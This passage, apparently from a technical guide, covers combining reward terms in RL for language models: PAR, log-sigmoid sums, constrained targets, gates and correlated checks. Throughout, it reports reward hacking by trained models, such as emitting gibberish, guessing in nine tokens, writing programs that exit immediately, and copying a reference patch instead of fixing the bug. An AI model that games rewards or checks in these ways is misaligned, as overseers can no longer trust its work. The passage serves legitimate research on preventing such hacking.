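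With several reference answers, PAR averages the sigmoids. The reward lies between 0 and 1 and equals the reward model's estimated probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. At the start of training, both answers come from the same model, so the difference between their scores is usually near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. The slope is 0.25 at zero, 0.045 at a difference of 3 points, and 0.007 at 5 points.

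Fu and colleagues compared PAR with other methods by using PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results on two benchmarks. The win rates compare each trained model with the model before reinforcement learning and adjust for answer length.

| Method | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Score on MT-Bench (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
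| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped near the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model. When asked for introductory slides about chips in aerospace, a model trained this way wrote a meaningless string of technical-sounding words. Clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its running mean didn't help, probably because the limits rose along with the scores. A fixed ceiling of 5 reduced the reward hacking. It is therefore better to fix a term's cap in advance than to tie it to the recent average.

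Applying the sigmoid to the raw score without subtracting r_ref did substantially worse. A single reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten. PAR's win rate stayed high during a second pass over the training data, but the rescaling method's fell.

Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on the critic, the second model that PPO trains to predict rewards. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions inaccurate, which leads to erratic updates. Fu and colleagues prove that PAR limits the variance of the total reward, but the limit is loose, allowing a variance of up to one million at their discount factor of 0.999.

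PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama 3.1 8B, the raw score rose throughout the later part of training while the win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. With PAR, the win rate ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, the raw score did slightly better than PAR, at 84% against 81%. Group normalisation may be part of the reason, because it enlarges the differences that the sigmoid shrank.

These experiments show that PAR can prevent a collapse, but Fu and colleagues report that it barely improved the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit was to lengthen the period in which stopping training would give a good model. They tested it only on dialogue, with models of up to 9 billion parameters and a single reward model instead of a composite reward. The AI judges seem reasonably reliable, since two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons and gave PAR-trained models win rates of 70.0% and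 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

### A sum that requires every property

When several scores all measure real goals, a plain sum lets a very high score on one make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, address this by taking the logarithm of the sigmoid:

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

An answer counts as good on a property if people prefer it to the reference answer for that property, so u is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. If the judgements on different properties are independent for a given prompt and answer, then

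u₁ + u₂ = log(probability that the answer is good on both)

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has 45% and 99%. The raw scores, measured from the reference, are 2.2 + 2.2 for the first answer and −0.2 + 4.6 for the second, so both total 4.4. The probabilities multiply to 0.81 and 0.45. With a standard penalty for drifting from the original model, training on the raw sum would treat the two answers alike, while training on the log-sigmoid sum would favour the first by a factor of 1.8.

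A sum of plain sigmoids doesn't have this property. An answer with probabilities of 99% and 2% would score 1.01, slightly more than one with 60% and 40%, although it almost certainly fails on one property. The logarithm prevents this because it falls steeply as a probability approaches zero. But it also gives u an upper limit of zero and no lower limit, so a single very bad score can produce a very large negative reward.

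Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They compared their method, a sum of log-sigmoid rewards, with a weighted sum of the raw scores, using the best of nine weightings. They then used a larger reward model, held out of training, to check whether answers beat the starting model's typical answer on both properties. The log-sigmoid sum did better whether the trained model stayed close to the original or moved far from it. The gap was largest in the models that moved furthest, where the raw sum led to reward hacking. In separate tests on one property at a time, the log-sigmoid reward also made models less likely to exploit the reward model by formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

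The reference score determines where the curve begins to flatten. Below it, u rises almost in a straight line, and above it, u soon almost stops rising. For a single property, Wang and colleagues suggest setting the reference at the score that 15% of the original model's answers exceed. Lowering one property's reference makes that term flatten sooner, so training concentrates on the others. Wang and colleagues therefore adjust the references instead of the weights. As with PAR, the curve needs a reference suited to each prompt. Using zero for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw score.

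Fu and colleagues got mixed results with the log-sigmoid. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 47.6% after adjusting for length and 53.8% without the adjustment. Their experiment used only one reward model, so it didn't test the method's main purpose, which is combining several properties. The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit, which may have made learning harder for the critic.

The log-sigmoid sum is a poor fit for the bug-repair reward because it requires a patch to resemble the reference as well as pass the tests, and resemblance is not a goal. Suppose a passing patch has a 95% chance of being correct and a failing one 5%, and the designer turns similarity into a probability with sigmoid(10 × (S − 0.5)). Patch A, which passes but differs from the reference, scores 0.95 × 0.047, or 0.045. Patch B, which fails but closely resembles the reference, scores 0.05 × 0.989, or 0.049, and ranks first.

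### Finding the proxy point

The ordering rule gives the highest safe cap, but a term may stop being useful well below it. A term's proxy point is the value beyond which raising it lowers true quality. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) located such points for a composite reward with a text-similarity term. The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so the results are more useful for explaining the method than as a guide to current models.

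Moskovitz and colleagues trained models to write the next line of a conversation. One reward term was the METEOR score against the line a person had written. The other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers used an average of several other metrics of wording and diversity as their measure of true quality. When they trained models on either term alone, this quality score first rose and then fell.

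They then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both terms together. Its highest point differed from the proxy points found for each term separately, because raising one term also tends to change the other. Targets from the joint surface gave better results than targets from each term alone. A similarity cap calibrated in a run without the other terms may therefore be wrong for the full reward.

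Moskovitz and colleagues didn't cut the terms off at these points. They adjusted the weights during training to hold each term's average at its target. In one version, the model maximises

closeness to the original model + μ₁ × (average of term 1 − θ₁) + μ₂ × (average of term 2 − θ₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the targets and μ₁ and μ₂ are learned weights, known as Lagrange multipliers. When a term is below its target, its weight rises. When it is above, the weight falls and can become negative, which turns the term into a penalty. A hard cap never does this. It only stops rewarding further increases, so similarity can continue to drift upward if something else in the reward raises it.

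They compared four ways of using the targets:

| Version | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the original, with both terms at their targets | Best at the end of training |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the original, with both terms at least at their targets | Almost as good |
| All-PPO | Maximise both terms without exceeding the targets | Worse |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise the squared distance from the targets | Worse |

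All-PPO is closest to an ordinary cap. It kept the terms below their limits, but its training was less stable. μ-PPO overshot the intent target, which may be why it finished slightly behind ξ-PPO. The comparison with ordinary PPO was reasonably fair, because Moskovitz and colleagues used ten trial runs to choose PPO's fixed weights, as many as they used to find the proxy points. When they trained for three times as long, ξ-PPO also maintained its quality better than PPO.

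The targets have to be fairly accurate. With targets 10% too low, quality rose faster at first but levelled off lower. With targets 10% too high, the model pushed both terms past the point where they were useful, which lowered quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also tried searching for the targets within a single run, by checking quality periodically and moving the targets toward better results. This saved a lot of computation, but the search sometimes settled on a combination that was only locally optimal. The test was also easy, because it had only two terms and a narrow range of plausible targets.

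Fu and colleagues found a similar limit in a newer model. The reward model's estimated preference matched the judge's win rates up to about 0.8. Above that, higher estimates were a weaker sign of quality. PAR keeps raising the reward past that point, but an answer can gain at most 0.2 more.

Learned weights can change advantages abruptly under GRPO. In an all-fail group, lowering similarity's weight has almost no effect on B's advantage while the weight stays positive, but once the weight becomes negative, the advantage jumps from 1.31 to −1.31. Moskovitz and colleagues avoid this by computing a separate advantage for each term and applying the weights to those advantages.

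### What a cap costs

The proxy point can't be found from the reward alone. Moskovitz and colleagues call this a weakness of all the methods they tested, because each needs at least occasional access to true quality. In bug repair, the tests can provide part of that information. A designer could train briefly with uncapped similarity, record the pass rate on held-out bugs, and note the average similarity at which the pass rate starts to fall. The cap should then be no higher than the lower of that value and the ordering rule's limit. On tasks without tests, the designer has to pay for human ratings or rely on a judge that may have its own flaws.

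Above the cap, greater similarity adds no reward, so the term stops helping the model improve. Muraleedharan Nair and colleagues prove that if the average reward is the same with and without an error, training has no systematic tendency to remove it. In their simulation, some queries contain unnecessary joins that never change the result. With execution as the only reward, these errors stayed at their initial rate of 20% after 2,000 steps, while visible errors of another type fell to 0.4%. A cap can similarly give better and worse answers the same reward. With c at 0.5, a failing patch with a similarity of 0.60 gets the same reward as one that is one character away from the working fix. This discards useful information on tasks such as moving code to a new library version, where a close match usually does mean a better answer.

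A low cap may keep the less reliable part of the score. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that text similarity was unreliable below 0.5 in program repair, and a cap of 0.5 rewards differences only in that range. If close copies are easy to exploit and distant matches are mostly noise, there may be no good value for the cap, and the designer needs a better similarity measure.

Once a term reaches its cap, other terms determine more of the reward. This can be harmless, as when Pourreza and colleagues' models mastered the format rewards first and then improved on the rewards for the query itself. But suppose the bug-repair reward also includes a small bonus for short patches. If every patch in a group fails and has a similarity above 0.5, only the bonus varies, so it determines the whole update. Training then pushes the model to write shorter patches instead of copying the reference. Each shaping term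 needs its own cap, and the designer has to check which term will determine the update when another stops varying.

Every exploit still works below the cap. In the example of the 200-line file with one wrong line, the unchanged file still earns the full 0.30 for whole-file similarity. The cap does remove the earlier incentive to prefer the unchanged file, because failed repairs that alter a few lines also earn 0.30. The term then only penalizes outputs that destroy most of the file, which may be worth having but does little to guide a repair. If the designer compares only the changed lines, a model can still collect the capped reward by copying the easy half of an edit and leaving the bug in place. Lowering the cap reduces the reward for this relative to a real fix, but in groups without a real fix it still earns the most unless the similarity reward also depends on another signal.

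## Paying a term only when another signal agrees

A capped similarity term pays less for a wrong patch, but it still pays. A gate makes the payment depend on a second measurement, the corroborating signal. In bug repair the obvious signal is the test result:

R = 0.4 T + 0.6 × T × S

A failing patch then gets no reward, however closely it copies the reference. This is a hard gate, where the term counts either fully or not at all. A smooth gate increases the term's weight gradually as the signal rises. With partial corroboration, the term adds some reward without the signal and more with it.

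### The hard gate on the four patches

Patch A earns 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.20, or 0.52, and the other three earn nothing. The advantages are 1.73 for A and −0.58 for the rest, exactly as if the tests were the only reward. Similarity starts to matter when a second patch passes, because it then ranks the passing patches against each other. Suppose that B, C and D passed as well, one after another, with their similarities unchanged:

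| Passing patches | A's advantage, hard gate | A's advantage, tests alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C | −0.19 | 0.58 |
| A, B, C, D | −1.36 | 0 |

In the last two rows, training makes a working fix less likely because it doesn't look like the reference. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct output can get a negative advantage when the terms are simply added, and the table shows that this can still happen with a hard gate. In a group of four with at least one failure, keeping the similarity weight to at most half the test weight prevents a negative advantage for a working fix. In a group of eight, the limit is a sixth of the test weight. When every patch passes, the weight cancels, so the designer has to drop such groups or accept a ranking by similarity. That ranking may be useful if the tests are weak, because similarity can then help separate real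 fixes from lucky ones, but with thorough tests it mostly teaches the model to write like the reference.

In the all-fail group, where E replaces A, all four rewards are zero and the model learns nothing.

### Paying for short answers only when they are correct

Liu and colleagues compared a hard gate with lower weights in their GDPO study. They trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B for 500 steps on competition mathematics, sampling 16 answers per problem. One term gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The other gave 1 for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens, but the gated version also required the answer to be correct. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried four weights for the length term.

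The table shows results on AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. The first number in each cell is accuracy and the second is the share of answers over 4,000 tokens, both in percent.

| Length weight | GRPO, plain sum | GRPO, gated | GDPO, plain sum | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.3 / 29.2 | 53.1 / 0.2 | 57.7 / 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 51.2 / 2.5 | 55.5 / 38.3 | 54.4 / 1.5 | 56.0 / 31.9 |
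| 0.5 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 57.7 / 32.1 |
| 0.25 | 53.3 / 4.9 | 56.8 / 51.2 | 54.7 / 3.9 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers exceeded the length limit. Every version trained on the plain sum ended up less accurate. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers by at most 1.3 points, and only a weight of 0.25 raised it noticeably. With GDPO and both weights at 1, the gate raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of over-length answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

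At a length weight of 1, the plain sum gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long correct one, and a model can produce a short wrong answer to any problem, however hard. In a smaller model trained with this reward, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped. With the gate, the 7-billion-parameter model's correctness fell only slightly early on and then recovered.

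Under GRPO, a weight of 0.25 already satisfies the ordering rule, because a short wrong answer earns 0.25 and a long correct one earns 1. The gate still added 3.5 points of AIME accuracy at that weight. Part of the gain probably comes from groups in which every answer is wrong. Training discards a group only if all its total rewards are equal, so under the plain sum, wrong answers of different lengths still pushed the model to write less. With the gate, those answers all earn zero, and training discards the group.

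Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the gate made no difference to GRPO at a length weight of 1 (68.3% with and without it), but at a weight of 0.25 it raised the average from 68.8% to 70.6%, close to the 71.2% of gated GDPO. Liu and colleagues also say that changing a weight has more predictable effects when the reward is gated. That is clear for GRPO, but under GDPO almost all of the change in AIME answer length came with the first reduction, from 1 to 0.75. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain of 4.6 points amounts to about 1.4 problems.

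### Why the gate should work in one direction

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested a gate against several other ways of combining two terms. Their formula is

R = T × (1 + λS) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much the second term can add. With λ at 1.5 this is 0.4 T + 0.6 × T × S, the hard gate above. In the experiments λ was 1, so a success without the second property earned 0.5 and a success with it earned 1.

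They trained models on hard mathematics problems with two different second terms. One rewarded answers under 200 tokens. The other rewarded any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution, so this term imitates a flaw in a grading program. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. The success rate is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

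| Reward | Success, with brevity term | Mean length in tokens | Success, with negative-answer term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Plain sum | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| Each term normalised separately | 21.7% | 9 | 2.1% |
| The smaller of the two terms | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

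A nine-token answer is just a guess. When asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, a smaller model trained on the plain sum replied "1" with no working. The gated model gave a short derivation and the right answer, 4. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked for the negative-answer term on this model, but they led the 1.7-billion-parameter version to give negative answers almost every time and succeed only 4.0% of the time.

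Taking the smaller of the two terms means an output must satisfy both to earn anything. This failed because a careful, correct solution of 300 tokens earned nothing, while a guess earned the full reward whenever it was right. A gate has to make the extra term depend on success while still rewarding success by itself. Patch A, for example, would earn nothing if a designer required both success and a similarity above 0.5.

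Li, Woo and colleagues also analyze a simplified model with three possible actions. One achieves nothing, one always earns the extra term but succeeds at the task only by coincidence, and one aims at the task. Under the gate, an output that earns only the extra term scores the same as a complete failure, so its advantage is never positive. They prove that the average update therefore leads to the task-directed action from any starting point and for any positive λ. The proof assumes two pass-or-fail terms and a task-directed action that sometimes succeeds.

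In the brevity experiment, gating lowered success rates by 5.3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.8 points for the smaller one, compared with training on correctness alone, but answers were 44% and 33% shorter. In programming tasks with a reward for fast code, the gated models passed the tests slightly more often than those trained on correctness alone, and their programs ran 11% to 14% faster. When the speed term instead rewarded only finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could do, the smaller model trained on the plain sum wrote programs that exited immediately and solved nothing.

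### Smooth gates for graded scores

A hard gate needs a clear verdict. Many outcome terms are graded, such as the share of tests passed, the word overlap with a correct answer or a reward model's score. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, report that a hard gate fails with continuous rewards like these. They multiply the outcome score by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

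R = outcome × 1 / (1 + α × length / mean length of the group)

Here α sets the strength of the length control. The outcome score multiplies the length factor, so length affects the reward little for a poor answer and more for a good one. In the paper's tests, this method raised AIME accuracy from 41.0% under standard GRPO to 44.0% and cut the average answer from 12,885 tokens to 8,760. Subtracting a length penalty lowered the task reward at every strength tested. The outcome score must not be negative, because a bad answer would then gain reward by getting longer. For example, a length factor of 0.5 would raise a score of −2 to −1.

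In bug repair with graded tests, a smooth gate can bring back the original problem. Suppose A passes all ten tests, B nine, C five and D none. Let f be the share passed, and let the gate be f × sigmoid(f), a formula Verma used for a search agent. The reward is 0.4 f + 0.6 × gate × S.

| Patch | Tests passed | Gate | S | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
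| B | 9 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.27 |
| C | 5 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.35 | −0.16 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | −1.49 |

B ranks first again, although it leaves the bug in place. The tenth test adds only 0.04 in direct reward, and the gate is nearly as open at nine tests as at ten. A would rank above B only if the similarity weight fell below about 0.087. For bug repair, a hard gate that opens only when every test passes is simpler. Liu and colleagues used one in their coding experiments, where the main reward was the share of tests passed but the length term counted only if all of them passed.

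### Verma's search agent

Verma replaced a plain sum with a smooth gate while developing the Wikipedia search agent whose later versions failed under separate normalisation. The agent's first composite reward added the same five terms, with F1, which measures word overlap, as the outcome term. The other four terms counted toward the reward even when the answer was wrong.

At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to an average of 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 that average had fallen to 19.9%, although the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and about 88% of answers were grounded. At step 1,302 the outputs grew until they hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests the limit wasn't the cause.

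The fall in accuracy is less certain than the two collapses. Verma's early checks used about 36 questions per dataset. If these averages came from six datasets of that size, a drop of 6.9 points could be due to chance.

The new reward was

R = F1 + g × (grounding − search cost − redundancy − action penalty), with g = F1 × sigmoid(F1)

The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped. To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Verma then changed or removed them one at a time:

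| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 only | Needless searches and collapse, stopped at about step 600 |
| Plain sum without the gate | Survived, but performed worse |
| Fixed-weight gate | Worst of the four changes to the reward's structure or training method |
| Gate, but no method for keeping outputs varied | Survived, but progress was erratic |
| Grounding removed | Out of memory at about step 618 |
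| Search cost removed | Paused at about step 250 |
| Redundancy removed | Not yet run |

Verma treats only the first four as finished evidence. They don't show that the gate alone prevented collapse, because training with the plain sum didn't collapse in this comparison either. Verma concludes that gating improved training quality and that the extra terms prevented the collapse seen with F1 alone. Verma reasons that several different terms are unlikely to stop varying at the same time, so some signal remains when F1 no longer distinguishes the answers.

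The agent's final performance is also uncertain. Its best version averaged 30.8% in one test and 23.1% in another, both with 500 questions per dataset, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. In a separate comparison on six benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 28.2%, below the 33.9% of Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter system.

### What smoothness does and does not do

Policy-gradient methods such as GRPO and PPO never differentiate the reward, although Verma prefers a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable and the updates stable. The reward enters the update only through the advantage, which is a number. The average reward, the sum of π(y | x) × R(y) over all outputs, changes smoothly with the model's parameters even if R jumps from 0 to 1 between two similar outputs.

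A smooth gate can still help by ranking partial answers. Suppose grounding is worth 0.4 and two answers each have an F1 of 0.5, but only one is grounded. The grounded answer earns 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.4, or 0.62, and the other earns 0.5. A hard gate that required an exact match would give both 0.5. A smooth gate also avoids a large difference in reward between answers just above and just below an arbitrary threshold. None of Verma's ablations compares the smooth gate with a hard one, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

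The same property weakens the protection against wrong answers. Wrong answers still get some reward for good behavior unless F1 is zero, although Verma writes that they get none. If the correct answer is "Treaty of Versailles" and the agent replies "Treaty of Paris", two of the three words match and F1 is 0.67. The gate is then 0.44, so this wrong answer gets 60% of the reward a correct one would get for the same behavior. A steeper curve would lower that reward, but it would also reduce the difference between partial answers that makes a smooth gate useful.

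### Penalties behind a gate

Three of the four terms behind Verma's gate are penalties, and the gate switches those off for wrong answers too. An agent that makes 20 repeated searches and then gives an answer with an F1 of zero gets the same reward as one that searches once and fails. Penalties behind a gate also need a limit, because correct answers receive them in full. If Verma's penalties exceeded the grounding reward by more than 1.37, a perfect answer would score below zero, and so below a complete failure.

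In a later chapter, Verma recommends setting different conditions for different terms. Checks on format, safety and repeated actions apply to every output. Rewards for progress count only when a program confirms a real change, such as the right values in a form. Efficiency and similar qualities count only after success or confirmed progress. In bug repair, a penalty for a patch that can't be applied would always count, but similarity would count only after the patch had succeeded or made confirmed progress.

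Penalising failed answers is also risky under GRPO. Li, Lou and colleagues describe a length reward used for Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model. It gives correct answers a bonus or a penalty depending on their length, but it can only penalise wrong ones. Suppose four wrong answers have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. The first three get a length score of 0 and an advantage of 0.58, while the longest gets a score of −0.5 and an advantage of −1.73. Because all four answers are wrong, the penalty alone determines the update, and it pushes the model to give up early. Li, Lou and colleagues report that training collapsed with this reward, which they attribute to additive shaping without a gate.

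Applying a penalty only on success doesn't make it safe either. Another tested method penalises length only on correct answers, relative to the other answers in the group. It kept accuracy at about 41% on AIME, but accuracy fell from 87.2% to 60.5% on the easier MATH500 benchmark. With a coefficient 20 times smaller, MATH500 accuracy was still only 76.0%. The coefficient cancels in groups where every answer is correct, which are common on easy problems. This can explain only part of the drop, because the multiplicative method has such groups too and scored 88.7%.

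The third term in Liu and colleagues' coding experiments was an ungated reward for code that runs without errors. With GDPO, adding it lowered the share of faulty programs on all four benchmarks. On Taco, for example, that share fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the average share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%. With GRPO, adding the same term raised the average share of tests passed on three of the four benchmarks, so the term doesn't always make code less likely to pass tests.

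Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, used separate penalties and no gate. Their models answered multiple-choice medical questions and had to write their reasoning in a marked section first. The reward was

R = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × leak penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The leak penalty uses text similarity to lower the reward. A program compares the embedding of the reasoning with those of stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity passes a threshold, that similarity becomes the penalty. The structure penalty subtracts a fixed amount when too many words come before the reasoning section. Both penalties apply whether or not the answer is correct.

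| Model and test | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties | Hacking without penalties | Hacking with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, familiar questions | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, new dataset | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, familiar questions | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, new dataset | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties worked well for Qwen, but on the new dataset Llama became less accurate and broke the rules more often. The experiments are small, with 1,000 training questions and 200 test questions per dataset. The hacking rate comes from the same phrase comparison and word count as the penalties, so it isn't a held-out measure. A model could avoid the listed phrases and still skip the reasoning.

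Separate penalties are useful for exploits that can occur in correct answers, because a correctness gate would let those answers through. Here, a model can choose the right option without reasoning about it. But a designer can only penalize exploits they already know about, while a gate withholds the reward from every output that fails it, including outputs that use an exploit nobody has thought of.

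### Cold start and partial corroboration

A hard gate gives no help before the model's first successes. At a pass rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight patches contain none that pass. The model then learns only from the few groups with a success, as it would from the tests alone, and the similarity term no longer provides the signal it was meant to add in the other groups. Verma warns that a gate, though a remedy for reward hacking, can recreate this cold-start problem on a hard task. The suggested remedies are to train on worked examples first, start with easier tasks or give partial credit.

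Training can work even when the model rarely succeeds at first. In the study by Li, Woo and colleagues, Qwen3-4B solved 7.6% of problems within four attempts before training, or about 2% per attempt if all the problems were equally hard. After training with the gate, it reached 58.1%. But a model that never succeeds on any prompt can't start learning this way.

*CADENCE* (2026), a method for training mathematical reasoning, at first gave its rewards only for correct answers. This brought back the sparse feedback it was designed to avoid, because a sound solution with one arithmetic slip received nothing. To restore some of the signal, *CADENCE* added partial credit for wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. About 49% of answers were correct and 12% of the rest received partial credit, so the share with any reward rose to about 55%. Numerical closeness is weak evidence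 of sound reasoning, though, because a guess can land near the right number and a small slip early in a calculation can lead far from it.

For bug repair, a designer could use the location of the edit as the second signal, capping similarity at 0.6 if the patch edits the function that contains the bug and at 0.3 otherwise. Suppose patches A and C edit that function, B puts nearly the same lines as the reference into a neighboring function, and D and E also edit the wrong place.

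| Patch | S that counts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage when E replaces A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (passes) | 0.20 | 0.52 | 1.48 | – |
| B | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.92 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.92 | −0.58 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.18 | – | −0.58 |

In the group with a passing patch, A ranks first and B is discouraged. C fails but gets a small positive advantage for editing the right function. Similarity can add at most 0.36, less than the 0.4 for passing, so the ordering rule holds.

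In the all-fail group, C gets the same advantage that a working fix would get in its place. The other three patches range in similarity from 0.45 to 0.95, but all of them are above the lower limit, so they get the same reward. The location check now decides the entire update, so it becomes the next target for reward hacking. The model may learn to find the faulty function, which is progress. But if the check only tests whether the patch touches the right function, the model may also learn to add a harmless line to every function that could be faulty. A stricter check could require that the patch edits no other function, but some bugs need changes in several functions.

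Once every failing patch edits the right function and has a similarity of at least 0.6, their rewards tie and the pressure ends. The designer can then switch to the hard gate, provided the model already fixes some bugs, because a model that fixes none would have nothing to learn from after the switch.

### When the corroborating signal is wrong

A gate passes on the errors of the signal that controls it. Suppose the tests never check the boundary case, so patch B passes although it leaves the bug in place. With tests alone, A and B would each get an advantage of 1.00. Because B passes, the hard gate also rewards its high similarity, and the advantages become 1.48 for B and 0.36 for A. The similarity term makes the error worse by giving the wrong patch a larger reward than the right one.

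If an unreliable test rejects the only working patch in a group, every reward is zero, so the model loses a useful example but doesn't learn anything wrong. A false failure does more damage when another patch in the group passes, because the rejected patch then gets a negative advantage even though it works.

The risk is greater when the signal comes from the model itself. Gwak and Ritter, for example, gave their extra reward for confidence patterns only when an answer matched the model's most common one. If six of eight answers contain the same mistake, those six can earn the extra reward but a correct answer cannot. Their design limits the damage somewhat, since the extra reward is small and does not affect the vote for the most common answer.

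Li, Woo and colleagues propose a way to choose the controlling term without knowing in advance which term to trust. They train a separate copy of the model on each term for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and choose the term that moved the model least. They reason that exploiting a flawed reward usually requires outputs the original model would almost never produce. In their experiments, the copies trained on brevity, speed or negative answers moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so the method chose correctness every time.

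They acknowledge that a small change in the model doesn't guarantee that a term measures the real goal. Text similarity could be a difficult case because code that resembles a programmer's fix is probably typical of the original model's output, so training on similarity alone might change the model less than training on the tests. The method would then choose similarity as the gate, and the reward for passing the tests would depend on the code's resemblance to the programmer's fix.

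## Choosing signals that do not fail together

A gate offers no protection when patch B is wrong but still passes the tests and scores high on similarity. A designer therefore needs to know how often two signals are wrong about the same patch, not just how often each one is wrong.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose two checks each wrongly pass 10% of bad outputs and wrongly fail 10% of good ones, and the reward requires both. If they err independently, a bad output passes both with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A good output passes both with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the pair rejects 19% of good outputs. If the checks err on exactly the same outputs, the second adds nothing and both figures stay at 10%. Most real pairs lie somewhere in between. With an error rate of p and a correlation of ρ between the errors, the share of outputs on which both checks err is

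p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Requirement | Bad outputs passed | Good outputs rejected | Good share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Both, independent errors | 1% | 19% | 62% |
| Both, errors correlated at 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% | 24% |
| Both, identical errors | 10% | 10% | 16% |

The last column assumes that 2% of outputs are good, as with a model that fixes a bug in one of every 50 attempts. At a correlation of 0.5, two checks are only slightly better than one.

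To tell whether two checks fail together, a designer has to measure the correlation between their errors, separately for good and bad outputs. Any two useful checks agree on most outputs because both track quality, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that their errors are correlated.

Adding more judges of the same kind helps little. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty reward checks, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges are equivalent to about two independent ones. If every pair of n judges has the same error correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Getting two from nine would correspond to a correlation of about 0.44, at which a hundred judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones.

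### Why measured error rates do not hold

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on a feature of the output that a model may learn to produce. Random errors mostly slow learning. In one study they cover, experimenters flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed when the rewards for 30% of the questions were flipped.

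Systematic errors can do far more damage. In another study, a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not lead to this exploit.

Against random errors, a second check does little for the average signal. The expected reward of a good output exceeds that of a bad one by

1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate

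This is 0.8 in every row of the table, because requiring both checks reduces false passes and increases false fails by the same amount. The second check makes the reward less noisy when most outputs are bad, but it helps most against systematic errors, since an exploit has to get past both checks.

Training then favours the exploits that fool both checks. Suppose the same patch always fools the same checks, and training multiplies each patch's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, as in the earlier toy calculation. Patches that pass both checks keep their relative proportions, and the rest disappear. If the checks' errors are independent and 2% of patches work at the start, 62% of the model's patches work after training and 38% fool both checks. The pair's false-pass rate rises from 1% to 100%, because the only bad patches left are those that both checks accept.

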